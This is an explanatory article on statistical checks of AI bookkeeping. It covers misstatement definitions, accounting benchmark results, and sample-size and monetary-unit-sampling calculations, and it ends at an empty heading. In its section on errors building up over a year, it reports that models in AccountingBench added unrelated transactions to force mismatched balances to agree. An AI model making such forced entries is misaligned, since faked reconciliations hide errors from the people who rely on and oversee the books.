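# Statistical checks on the output of AI accounting systems

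## What is an AI accounting system, and what counts as an error in its books?

Accounting is recording what a business buys, sells, owns and owes, and summarising those records in financial statements. An AI accounting system is software that does part of this work with a machine-learning model. It reads documents, assigns each transaction to an account, writes the entry, and compares the company's records with those of its bank and suppliers. Some companies already rely heavily on such software. Garner Health is a healthcare company with close to 750 employees, four of them in accounting. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, its finance chief, Jake Shuster, described running everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

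Four people cannot check all of that work by redoing it by hand. Statistical tests on the finished records take less work. They can estimate how many entries are wrong and how much money is misstated, and show whether accuracy is changing. All of these tests require first deciding what makes an entry wrong.

### One invoice, from document to month-end close

The calculations below use an invented company. Its AI system posts 100,000 entries a month, worth $50 million in total, so the average entry is $500. In late March a repair firm fixes one of the company's forklifts and emails an invoice for $1,200, dated March 28 and payable in 30 days.

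In *AccountAgent*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that would handle this document in a fixed order. A model reads the page and extracts the supplier, the tax rate and the amount. The system then matches the purchase to an account, using stored knowledge about the industry, and generates a voucher, the record that supports an entry in the books. They claim high accuracy but report no test of it, so the paper is evidence only of how such a system works.

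The voucher leads to a journal entry with two sides:

- debit repairs expense, $1,200
- credit accounts payable (what the company owes its suppliers), $1,200

This is double entry, in which every transaction goes into at least two accounts and the debits must equal the credits. In bookkeeping, a debit raises an expense or an asset, and a credit raises a debt or revenue. When the company pays in April, another entry debits accounts payable and credits cash, which clears the debt to the repair firm. The ledger is the full collection of accounts, each with its entries and balance.

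Next comes reconciliation, in which the system compares two records of the same thing, such as the ledger's figure for the repair firm and the statement the firm sends. A difference may have a harmless cause, such as a payment still in transit, or it may point to a missing invoice. It is wrong to remove the difference with an unsupported balancing entry, which reflects no real transaction and is made only to force the two totals to agree.

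At the month-end close, the company completes its records for March and prepares its statements. If the repair firm has not sent its invoice by March 31, the company still has to record the cost, because the repair took place in March. It enters an estimate, which accountants call an accrual. Some designs divide this work among several programs. The catalogue of finance agents in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes separate agents for accruals, journal entries, and discrepancies between goods received and invoices.

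Accounting processes differ in how many people see an entry before it reaches the ledger. *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, a guide from the audit firm BDO, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. In the traditional process, a preparer writes the entry and a reviewer posts it. When AI supports the process, the model drafts the entry, the preparer checks and submits it, and the reviewer posts it, so two people still see it. In the third version, the AI submits the entry itself and only the reviewer is left, which BDO regards as a different workflow that may need additional audit attention. The invented company's system posts entries directly, and people check some of them afterwards.

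### Classifiers and agents

Two quite different kinds of model can choose the account for the forklift invoice.

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from past examples to sort items into fixed categories. Here the examples are old invoices and the accounts that bookkeepers chose for them. The classifier takes a fixed set of inputs from an invoice, such as the supplier's name, the wording and the amount, and computes a probability for every account. It might give 91% to repairs, 7% to equipment and 2% to everything else. The system chooses the most probable account, or sends the invoice to a person if that probability is too low. Until someone retrains the classifier, the same inputs normally produce the same answer.

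A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives a task and replies with either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If it requests a tool, other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model replies again. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on month-end work at made-up companies. The agents had 91 tools, including ones for opening PDFs, searching mail, running code and posting to accounting software, and a limit of 500 steps per task. Such an agent could look up earlier invoices from the repair firm, or find an email showing that the work was really an upgrade, which might belong in a different account. A classifier would miss that email unless it was one of the classifier's inputs.

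The flexibility comes with less consistent results. Benchek and colleagues ran each model eight times on each task, and the models got far more tasks right at least once than they got right all eight times. Running an agent again on the March invoice therefore does not show what it did in March, so a checker needs the records of the original run.

Goel (2026), in *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here’s What that Means for Auditors*, makes a related distinction between systems that follow strict predefined logic and systems that interpret data freely. Goel, who runs Maxima, a vendor in this market, considers the first kind testable and consistent, and says the second may make up details. A trained classifier falls somewhere between the two, because it applies the same rules every time but nobody wrote them down.

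### Misstatement and materiality

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), defines a misstatement in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2016) as a difference between what a company reports and what the accounting rules require. The difference can be in an item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies, uses nearly the same definition in *AS 2810*, its standard on evaluating audit results. Both definitions cover fraud as well as honest error.

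The system can get the forklift invoice wrong in five ways, which match five of the categories that auditors use under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020): occurrence, completeness, accuracy, cutoff (the right period) and classification (the right account).

| What is wrong | March debit | March credit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair never happened | Repairs $1,200 | Payables $1,200 | Costs and debts $1,200 too high |
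| The entry is missing | None | None | Costs and debts $1,200 too low |
| The amount is wrong (digits swapped) | Repairs $2,100 | Payables $2,100 | Costs and debts $900 too high |
| The period is wrong (posted in April) | None | None | March costs and debts $1,200 too low, April costs $1,200 too high |
| The account is wrong | Equipment $1,200 | Payables $1,200 | Costs $1,200 too low, assets $1,200 too high |

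Debits equal credits in every row of the table. Accountants test this equality with a trial balance, a list of all account balances in two columns that should have the same total. A trial balance detects an entry that has only one side or whose two sides differ, but it detects none of the five errors in the table. Nobody can tell the missing entry from the late one by looking at March's ledger, because neither appears there.

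Errors are harder to define when the amount is an estimate. Suppose the invoice has not arrived, the evidence supports any accrual between $1,100 and $1,300, and the system records $900. Under AS 2810, the misstatement is $200, the difference between $900 and the nearest reasonable figure. An accrual of $1,150 would not be a misstatement, even if the invoice later came in at $1,200. The FRC classes misstatements like the $900 accrual as judgmental and separates them from factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt.

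Only some misstatements matter to the people who read the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* uses a US Supreme Court test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Auditors turn this into a dollar figure for the statements as a whole. They then set a lower figure for each account, the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest total misstatement they will accept there. It has to be lower because uncorrected and undetected errors can add up across accounts. Under *AS 2810*, even a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an illegal payment.

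The invented company treats a month's entries as a single account when setting error limits. It tolerates an error rate of up to 0.5%, or 500 wrong entries, and a misstatement of up to $500,000, or 1% of the value posted. Meeting one limit does not guarantee meeting the other. If 500 entries of average size were wrong by their full value, the misstatement would be $250,000, half the limit. One fictitious entry of $600,000 would exceed the misstatement limit with an error rate of only 0.001%.

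### Three kinds of check

A fixed rule gives a definite yes or no. For example, debits must equal credits, no invoice number may appear twice for one supplier, and an invoice must agree with its purchase order. A computer can apply such rules to all 100,000 entries at almost no cost, and the PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists this kind of automation as one situation in which auditors might test every item. But a rule covers only the errors its writer thought of.

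An output test is a statistical test of the records the system produces, done without looking inside the model. A checker might compare a sample of entries with their source documents, or look for unusually many payments just below the amount that requires a manager's approval.

An internals check examines how the model reaches its output by looking at its design, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for one document) or the inputs it relies on. Such a check might show that the model assigned the forklift invoice to repairs based only on the supplier's name, ignoring the description of the work. The entry would still be correct, so comparing it with the invoice would not reveal the problem. But if the same supplier sold the company a new forklift, the model would wrongly record the purchase as a repair.

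To judge whether an entry is wrong, a checker needs a reference answer, which is the correct treatment as determined by a qualified person from source documents. Scans and the fields the system extracts from them are a poorer basis for that answer. AS 1105 ranks original documents above digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion, and a checker who works from the extracted fields will repeat any misreading. A second AI model's opinion does not count as a reference answer. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, told The Daily Upside that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same vulnerabilities.

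Having qualified people write reference answers is slow and expensive. If each answer took ten minutes (another invented figure), a full month of entries would take about 16,700 hours, or a month's full-time work for 104 people. Benchek and colleagues needed 42 accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, to write and solve the 160 tasks in their benchmark.

Experts also disagree. When three of them independently graded the same model answers against written criteria, any two agreed 92.8% of the time, and Benchek and colleagues settled the rest by majority vote. Grading an answer is a different task from booking an invoice, so the figure does not carry over directly. But a company will struggle to measure an error rate of 0.5% if even 1% of its reference answers are wrong.

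### Samples, alarms and repeated errors

Checkers use samples because reference answers are expensive. The population is the full set of items that a conclusion is about, here usually the month's 100,000 entries. A random sample is selected from it by chance, and in the simplest case every entry is equally likely to be chosen. Picking suspicious entries by hand is often sensible, but under AS 1105 the results cannot be projected to the whole population. If a checker pulls the 300 strangest entries and finds 30 wrong, the company can correct those 30 but cannot conclude that 10% of all entries are wrong.

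The choice of which records to sample from matters as much as how the sample is drawn. An invoice that was never entered in the ledger can't appear in a sample of ledger entries. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, teaches its exam candidates to test for such omissions by starting from the underlying documents and tracing them to the ledger.

The upper bound is the highest error rate or misstatement still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, here 95%. Suppose a checker draws 300 entries at random and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1%, because if 1% of all entries were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. So finding no errors in 300 entries does not establish that the company is within its 0.5% limit.

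Power is the probability that a test detects an error of a given size if there is one. The same 300 entries have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry if 1% of the population is wrong, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% is. They have a 0.3% chance of including the single fictitious entry of $600,000.

A false alarm is a test result that indicates an error where there is none. Suppose a test flags invoices with the same supplier and amount in one month as likely duplicates, and the repair firm, which charges a flat $1,200 per visit, came twice in one month. Both invoices are genuine, but someone has to spend time confirming that. In a large population, even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. If 500 of the 100,000 entries are wrong and a test flags 1% of the correct ones, it produces 995 false alarms, about twice the number of real errors.

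Errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors have scattered causes, such as a smudged digit, and move the totals in both directions. Systematic errors share one cause and usually move the totals the same way. Suppose the system gets 420 repair invoices of $1,200 each wrong in a month. If each error were equally likely to double the cost or drop it, most of the errors would cancel, and the net misstatement would typically be around $25,000. If the system instead posted all 420 repairs to equipment, costs would be $504,000 too low. That exceeds the company's money limit, even though the error rate of 0.42% is within its tolerance.

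Auditors already have to consider this possibility with human bookkeepers. Under AS 2810, they may not assume that an error is an isolated occurrence. The concern is larger when one model makes every entry, because the same mistake can affect every similar invoice in a month. Goel sees the consistency as an advantage. He argues that if the system applies the same logic throughout, auditors can test a representative set of rules and gain confidence in the full dataset. This works for a system with explicit rules, provided auditors check each rule against accounting standards. Confirming that the system follows the rule is not enough, since the system in the forklift example followed its rule all 420 times. A language-model agent may have no stable rule to test, in which case auditors have to compare entries with documents.

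## How often do AI accounting systems make errors?

Published error rates for AI accounting vary widely, mostly because the tests count different things. In one 2026 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), the best model answered 79% of short accounting questions correctly. In another, the best model got an entire month-end task right in fewer than 10% of attempts. The invented company needs to compare its 0.5% limit with the share of ledger entries that are wrong at a working company, which neither benchmark measures.

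### APEX-Accounting

APEX-Accounting is the harder of the two benchmarks. Mercor, which evaluates AI models and sells training data, built it with Ramp, which makes finance software. Its 160 tasks are split evenly among ten fictional companies, each with a ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs as they stood at a month-end. The agent has to reconcile accounts, enter data, explain variances or prepare schedules and accruals. It receives a short request that doesn't list the files it needs, and an average task depends on about eight files.

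Accountants wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each task, with an average of 13.7 criteria, and a language model grades the agent's answer against it. Benchek and colleagues describe one example in detail. At a fictional law firm, the agent had to check whether costs paid on behalf of clients were in the right account. The planted error was $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees booked as an expense instead of an asset. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, found the bills and the ledger but never opened the document that set out which costs the firm could recover. The asset account and the supporting ledger both had zero balances, and the model treated this match as evidence that nothing needed adjusting. Its only correction was to relabel $2,950 of other costs, and it met 11 of the 24 criteria.

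Benchek and colleagues tested nine models. The table lists the top four and the lowest scorer. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

| Model | Criteria met (average) | Tasks solved, single run | Solved at least once in eight runs | Solved in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
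| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

For 93 of the 160 tasks (58%), no model produced a full solution on any run. Flawed tasks probably explain few of these failures, because independent experts who solved 20 of the tasks from scratch disagreed with the official answer on only one, and there on just 3 of its 19 criteria.

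The selection of tasks matters more. The accountants wrote 599 candidate tasks, but leading models all scored so well on them that their scores barely differed. Mercor therefore kept the companies on which three earlier models had done worst. So 56.4% is a score on work chosen because models struggle with it, and it doesn't measure the accuracy of AI on ordinary bookkeeping.

Benchek and colleagues had a language model classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, using categories they had developed with accountants. It attributed 53 of the 74 to reasoning errors and none to a failure to operate the tools. Typically the model being tested found the right documents, often computed the right intermediate figure, and then applied the wrong rule. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.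 Different models sometimes made the same mistake. On one inventory task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted an incorrect cost variance taken from the same source. A model used to check another model's work may therefore repeat its errors.

### Consistency from run to run

*Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) treats the last column of the table as the main result, because accounting work has to be right every time. A company closes its books every month, and an agent that handles the lease schedule correctly in March may get it wrong in April.

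The figure of 2.6% is easy to misread, though. If every task had the same chance p of success on each run, and the runs were independent, the chance of eight successes in a row would be p^8. Setting p^8 = 0.026 gives p ≈ 0.63, which describes a moderately good but erratic agent. That agent would also solve almost every task at least once in eight runs, since its chance of doing so would be 1 − (1 − 0.63)^8, or more than 99.9%.

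GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 2.6%, solved only 17.9% of tasks at least once. The assumption also fails if we start from the model's single-run rate of 8.4%.

| | If every task had p = 0.63 | If every task had p = 0.084 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single run | 63% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Solved at least once in eight runs | over 99.9% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Solved in all eight runs | 2.6% | practically 0% | 2.6% |

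No single value of p fits all three rows, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty for the model, with a small group of them accounting for most of its successes. The model failed about 82% of tasks in all eight runs, succeeded on 2.6% in all eight, and succeeded in roughly 38% of runs on the remaining 15%.

Mercor (2026) gives one reason for the variation in that middle group, based on a sister benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks. On some tasks, a model searched the company's messages and interpreted them correctly in one run but did not look for the information at all in another.

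This pattern limits what a company can learn by running its agent again. A second run can expose entries on which the agent wavers. It gives no warning about a type of invoice that the agent always books to the same wrong account. If 400 of the invented company's entries were wrong and 300 of those errors were of the stubborn kind, a comparison of two runs could reveal at most 100. (An agent that fails a task eight times may also fail it in eight different ways, which a comparison would pick up. The published figures do not separate the two cases.)

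The 2.6% is also imprecise. It amounts to about four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 5.2%. Errors by the grading model may also have lowered it. When experts judged that an answer met a criterion, the grader agreed 97.4% of the time, but its errors add up over a whole rubric. If its mistakes were independent, a flawless answer to an average task would receive full marks only about 70% of the time, and eight flawless answers in a row would all receive them about 6% of the time. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a grader tends to misjudge the same ambiguous criterion on every run, and it also passes some answers that it should fail. Even so, grading errors affect the score for solving a task on all eight runs more than the average share of criteria met. The finding that most tasks fail on every run is more reliable, since chance errors by the grader would rarely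 fail eight correct answers in a row.

### Newer models

Scores have risen since July 2026. Mercor has revised APEX-Accounting. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first, meeting 71.5% of the criteria, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%.

Some of the 15-point rise over the July leader may come from the revision. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes the revised benchmark, which has 100 tasks instead of 160, averages four runs instead of three for the main score, and penalises models for hedging across several answers. The penalty would lower scores, while the change of tasks could raise or lower them. Mercor still concludes that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, and that the gap between tasks solved at least once and tasks solved every time widens with more runs.

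Consistency has probably improved too, though the best evidence comes from other professions. In the banking, consulting and law benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of tasks on all four of its runs. The tasks are different, and succeeding on all four runs is easier than succeeding on all eight, so this result cannot be compared with the 2.6%. It is still a reason not to quote the 2.6% as describing current systems.

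### Errors that build up over a year

The data for each company in APEX-Accounting is fixed at a single month-end, so mistakes cannot accumulate. They could in AccountingBench, an older benchmark that Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published in July 2025. It had models close the books of a real business, using a year of its records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* cites the test as evidence that language models are not suited to accounting tasks.

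The models' accuracy fell from above 95% in the first months to below 85% later in the year. They carried early errors into later months, and when two balances disagreed, the models sometimes added unrelated transactions to force a match. A forced match is worse than an unresolved difference because the reconciliation looks correct and nobody has a reason to investigate.

Uncorrected errors can accumulate even if the model doesn't become less accurate. Suppose the hypothetical company's system wrongly books 400 entries a month, each overstating the same asset by $500, and nobody corrects them. The monthly error rate stays at 0.4%, within the company's limit, but the asset is overstated by $200,000 at the end of January and by $2.4 million at the end of December. Income and expense accounts restart at zero each year, but asset and debt balances carry forward, so errors in them remain until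 someone fixes them. Monitoring therefore has to track both the rate of new errors and the uncorrected errors that have accumulated.

AccountingBench is weak evidence of how often current systems make errors, because it covered only one company and the models it tested are more than a year old. But it used real books, and each month's work affected the next, so it is closer to working conditions than a set of separate questions.

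### Figures from vendors

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 24 models on short questions. DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 4.7 first with 79.2% correct, followed by GPT-5.4 with 77.3%. Two versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023, come last with 19.8%. The 101 questions cover eight types of work:

- classifying bank transactions (13 questions)
- creating journal entries (13)
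- accounts payable (13)
- accounts receivable (12)
- bank reconciliation (12)
- financial reporting (13)
- month-end close, including accruals and depreciation (12)
- multiple-choice questions on accounting concepts (13)

Fixed rules, rather than a grading model, mark each answer right or wrong. Each question comes with a chart of accounts and just enough context to answer it, so the system doesn't have to search for documents as it does in APEX-Accounting. This probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

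DualEntry publishes only overall accuracy for each model. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, an earlier edition covering 19 models, reported that none passed 70% and that even the strongest did well in some types of work and poorly in others. A ranking by type would be of little use anyway, since with 13 questions in a type, a single answer moves the score by almost eight percentage points. The overall scores are imprecise too. If the 101 questions were a random sample of accounting work, a score of 79.2% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 86%.

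Readers should be cautious about the table's score for Claude Opus 4.6. At 38.6%, it is well below that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (55.4%), and roughly half that of its successor, Opus 4.7. The cause is more likely to be how Opus 4.6 handled the prompt or the answer format than a real collapse in accounting skill that the next version reversed. DualEntry acknowledges that prompts and task framing affect its results.

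Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives, for *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Among the executives, 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Yet 84% were at least somewhat confident in AI output that no human had reviewed, and only 11% thought their data was good enough for AI use.

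The 26% is a share of executives, not an error rate. A company that found one wrong figure in a million counts the same as one that found thousands, and a company whose auditors never looked counts as having none. The question also covered all AI output, not only bookkeeping. Workiva has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells traceability, which such a result makes more attractive. The survey does support the narrower claim that errors get past whatever review these companies have and that many executives trust the output anyway.

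Few companies seem able to supply a better number. According to KPMG (2026), another firm that sells assurance, only 29% of organisations track where AI adoption fails, and 42% are fully ready to have their AI-enabled finance processes independently checked. A proper field measurement would check a random sample of the entries an AI system had posted at a working company against their reference answers, which none of the surveys or benchmarks above did.

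### Why a company has to test its own records

The mix of routine and difficult entries can alone determine whether a system is accurate enough. Suppose the invented company's system gets 0.1% of routine entries wrong and 10% of difficult ones. If 2% of the 100,000 monthly entries are difficult, it makes 298 errors a month and meets the 0.5% limit. If 5% are difficult, it makes 595 errors and exceeds the limit. The company cannot get either total from a benchmark made up mostly of difficult tasks, because the benchmark was built without data on the company's mix.

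A model's results also depend on its spending limit and the software around it. When Benchek and colleagues limited spending to $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria, and with a limit of $50 it met 55.2%. Muse Spark 1.1 rose only from 47.2% to about 52% over the same range. Replacing the general-purpose software around the model with a version designed for accounting made little difference on average, but it raised Grok 4.5's score by 7.5 points. A company that buys a product built on Fable 5 may not know the vendor's spending limit, even though the company's results depend on it.

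These tests also leave out human involvement. APEX-Accounting removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for more information, and it excludes any work that needs a human partway through. A company whose system sends doubtful invoices to a bookkeeper could do much better than the benchmark suggests, provided the system correctly identifies them.

A rubric criterion involving $23,500 counts as much as one about a label, so a score of 56% or 71% cannot be converted into dollars misstated. The scores are also too imprecise to test against a limit of 0.5%. Gemini 4 Argon's 71.5% has a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points either way, nearly ten times the error rate that the invented company will tolerate.

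More realistic benchmarks would solve only part of this. *Finch*, for example, uses real files from financial institutions and from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, including 15,000 spreadsheets and 500,000 emails in their original, messy state. But these files come from other companies, and no public test includes the invented company's forklift repairs, its suppliers' invoice layouts or its own rules on what counts as equipment.

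A benchmark is more useful for choosing a product and deciding which entries to check most closely. The failures in APEX-Accounting suggest focusing on accruals, allocations and restricted funds, which require difficult judgment even though the documents are easy to find. To estimate how many of its 100,000 entries are wrong, the company has to check a random sample of them against the evidence.

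## What can a random sample show about the error rate and the money misstated?

If the invented company's checker draws 598 entries at random and finds no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the month's entries are wrong. At ten minutes per entry, checking the sample takes about 100 hours, compared with 16,700 hours for checking every entry. To set a limit on the money misstated, the checker has to draw the sample differently, because a few large entries can account for most of a misstatement.

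### The smallest sample that supports the claim

Suppose a share p of the month's entries is wrong. An entry picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p, and n such entries are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The checker wants n to be large enough that, if p were exactly at the limit, an error-free sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

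For p = 0.005 this gives 2.9957 / 0.0050125 = 597.6, which rounds up to 598.

Solving the same equation for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n entries without an error. *Statistical Audit Sampling with R*, an unfinished textbook, works through a sample of 60 items with no misstatements, for which the bound is 4.87%. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small and ln 0.05 is close to −3. It gives 5% for 60 items and 0.502% for 598.

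The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not the probability that this particular month is within the limit. If the true error rate were 0.5% or higher, at most 5% of samples of this size would contain no errors.

The formula treats every draw as independent, as if the checker put each entry back before drawing the next. Checkers actually sample without replacement, and the exact calculation for that uses the hypergeometric distribution, but here it only lowers the requirement from 598 entries to 596. A small company can't reduce its sample in proportion to its size, because even with only 2,000 entries a month it would need to check 517 of them to support the same claim.

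### What happens when the sample contains errors

If a sample of n contains k errors, the exact binomial upper bound is the error rate p at which a sample of that size would contain k or fewer errors just 5% of the time. Finding one error in a sample of 598, instead of none, raises the bound from 0.50% to 0.79%. The observed rate of 0.17% is well within the company's limit, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 0.5%.

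A test that passes only with zero errors will also fail many good systems. If 0.1% of entries are wrong, a fifth of what the company tolerates, there is still a 45% chance that a sample of 598 contains at least one of them. A larger sample leaves room for a few errors:

| Errors allowed | Entries needed for a 0.5% limit | Chance of passing if 0.1% of entries are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
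| 1 | 947 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,258 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,549 | 93% |

The checker has to choose a row before starting. A checker who finds one error in 598 entries and then checks 349 more, hoping to meet the standard for 947, gives a bad system a second chance to pass. If exactly 0.5% of entries were wrong, the system would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Some methods let the checker stop at any point without this problem. *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021) describes one for audit sampling that keeps a running score, starting at 1. With the 0.5% limit and one reasonable setting of the method, each correct entry multiplies the score by about 1.0038 and each wrong entry divides it by 4. The checker accepts the month if the score reaches 20. If the true rate were at or above the limit, the score would not tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most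 5%. With this setting, the checker needs 797 entries if none is wrong and 1,166 if one is. Both are about 200 more than the fixed plans require, but the checker can look at the results along the way. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of test to amounts of money and to samples guided by an AI system's scores.

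### When the reviewer misses errors

All of these numbers depend on the reviewer recognising every wrong entry in the sample. The risk of missing one is part of what auditors call nonsampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for a reason other than the sampling. PCAOB's *AS 2315* separates this from the risk that the sample differs from the population.

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If 0.5% of entries are wrong, the reviewer will report an error in 0.4% of those examined. The equation becomes (1 − 0.8 × 0.005)^n = 0.05, and the company needs 748 entries with no reported errors to make the same claim. If it stops at 598, the upper bound is 0.625% instead of 0.5%.

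The company can estimate the reviewer's catch rate by planting known errors among the entries, but a small trial gives an imprecise estimate. If the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 68%. Planning for a 68% catch rate raises the required sample to 880 entries. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the AI system makes, because a reviewer who spots every swapped digit may still overlook a plausible but wrong account.

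A larger sample only helps if the reviewer has some chance of catching each type of error. Suppose the reviewer and the AI system both classify forklift upgrades as repairs. The reviewer will approve every such entry, however many the sample contains. The opposite mistake, reporting a correct entry as wrong, is easier to fix because a second person can re-examine the few reported errors. That person could find the errors the reviewer missed only if the company also had some of the approved entries checked again.

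### Why the checker should draw entries, not batches

Whole batches, such as all invoices from one supplier or everything the system processed in one run, may be more convenient to review. But reviewers can learn far less from a sample of batches, because entries in a batch often share a cause of error.

In an extreme case, the company's 100,000 entries form 1,000 batches of 100, and every batch is either entirely right or entirely wrong. An error rate of 0.5% then means five bad batches. A checker who reviews six random batches looks at 600 entries but has about a 97% chance of missing all five bad batches. The checker would have to draw 450 batches, or 45,000 entries, to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad batch.

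Real batches are rarely this uniform. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries per batch and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same batch. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. Six hundred entries drawn in batches would then give about as much information as 101 drawn individually, and an error-free result would give an upper bound of around 3% on the error rate.

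Drawing individual entries at random avoids the problem, even if the errors are clustered. If 500 entries are wrong, a random sample of 598 is equally likely to miss them all whether they sit in five batches or are scattered over hundreds. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review by a panel of the US National Research Council, explains that once the books exist, the recorded and correct amounts are fixed and only the selection of the sample is random. The 95% therefore holds without any assumption about how the errors arose.

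That guarantee covers only the month from which the checker drew the sample. A clean sample from March does not show that the system will handle a supplier's new invoice layout in April. If the checker finds an error, it makes sense to look at the rest of that entry's batch, because similar entries may also be wrong. The company should correct any errors there but leave the extra entries out of the calculation, because the checker did not choose them at random.

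### Monetary unit sampling

A random sample of entries is a poor way to set an upper bound on the money misstated. It would almost certainly miss the single fictitious $600,000 entry in the earlier example, which exceeds the company's limit.

Monetary unit sampling deals with this by giving every dollar the same chance of selection. The panel traces the method's use in American auditing to Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented results in 1963. The method works as follows for the invented company.

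1. The checker divides the tolerable misstatement by a factor that depends on the confidence level. For 95% confidence and no expected errors, the factor is 3.00, the same 3 as in the rule of three. The result, $500,000 / 3.00 = $166,667, is the sampling interval.
2. The checker puts the entries in random order and keeps a running total of their amounts, up to $50 million. Dividing $50 million by the interval gives 300 selections.
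3. The checker picks a random starting point within the first interval, say the 40,000th dollar, and then takes every 166,667th dollar after it.
4. For each selected dollar, the reviewer examines the whole entry that contains it and works out the taint, the share of the recorded amount that is misstated.

An entry's chance of selection is its amount divided by the interval, which gives 0.7% for the $1,200 forklift invoice and 6% for an entry of $10,000. Any entry of $166,667 or more is certain to be selected, including the fictitious $600,000 entry. Entries with zero or negative amounts, such as credit notes, need a separate test.

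The method is also more likely to catch many small errors that add up to a large sum. In the earlier example, the system posted 420 repairs of $1,200 each to equipment, a total of $504,000. A random sample of 300 entries would miss all of them 28% of the time, while a sample of 300 dollars would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Each of these entries has a taint of 1, because none of its $1,200 belongs in the equipment account.

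### From one wrong entry to an upper bound

Suppose the reviewer finds one error, an entry of $10,000 that should be $6,000. The misstatement is $4,000, which is 0.4 of the recorded amount, so the taint is 0.4. The selected dollar stands for an interval of $166,667, so the checker projects a misstatement of 0.4 × $166,667 = $66,667 for the whole month.

This projection is the best single estimate, but the checker needs an upper bound. Auditors often use Stringer's formula. It starts from the upper bounds for counting errors, which at 95% confidence correspond to factors of 2.996 for no errors (rounded up to 3.00 for planning), 4.744 for one, 6.296 for two and 7.754 for three. The Stringer bound has two parts:

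- The basic allowance is 2.996 × $166,667, or about $499,300. It covers errors that the sample may have missed, and the checker needs it even if the sample contains no errors.
- For the error found, the factor rises by 4.744 − 2.996 = 1.748. Because the entry was only 40% wrong, the checker adds 40% of this increase, 1.748 × 0.4 × $166,667, or about $116,500.

The total is about $616,000. When there are several errors, the checker ranks the taints from largest to smallest and multiplies the largest by the first increase in the factor, the next by the second, and so on.

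The bound exceeds $500,000, so the account fails the test. The sample can't rule out a misstatement above that limit, but the estimate is still $66,667. The result does not mean that the books are misstated by $616,000, or even that they are probably over the limit. If the checker had expected an error like this one and planned for 370 selections, the same finding would have produced a bound just under $500,000.

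A sample drawn by dollars contains too many large entries to directly give the share of entries that are wrong. In the accounts receivable data that the panel reviewed, the median error rate was 2.4% by item and 4.0% by dollar. The invented company has a limit for each, so it must either draw two samples or reweight the entries in one.

### Why the usual confidence interval fails

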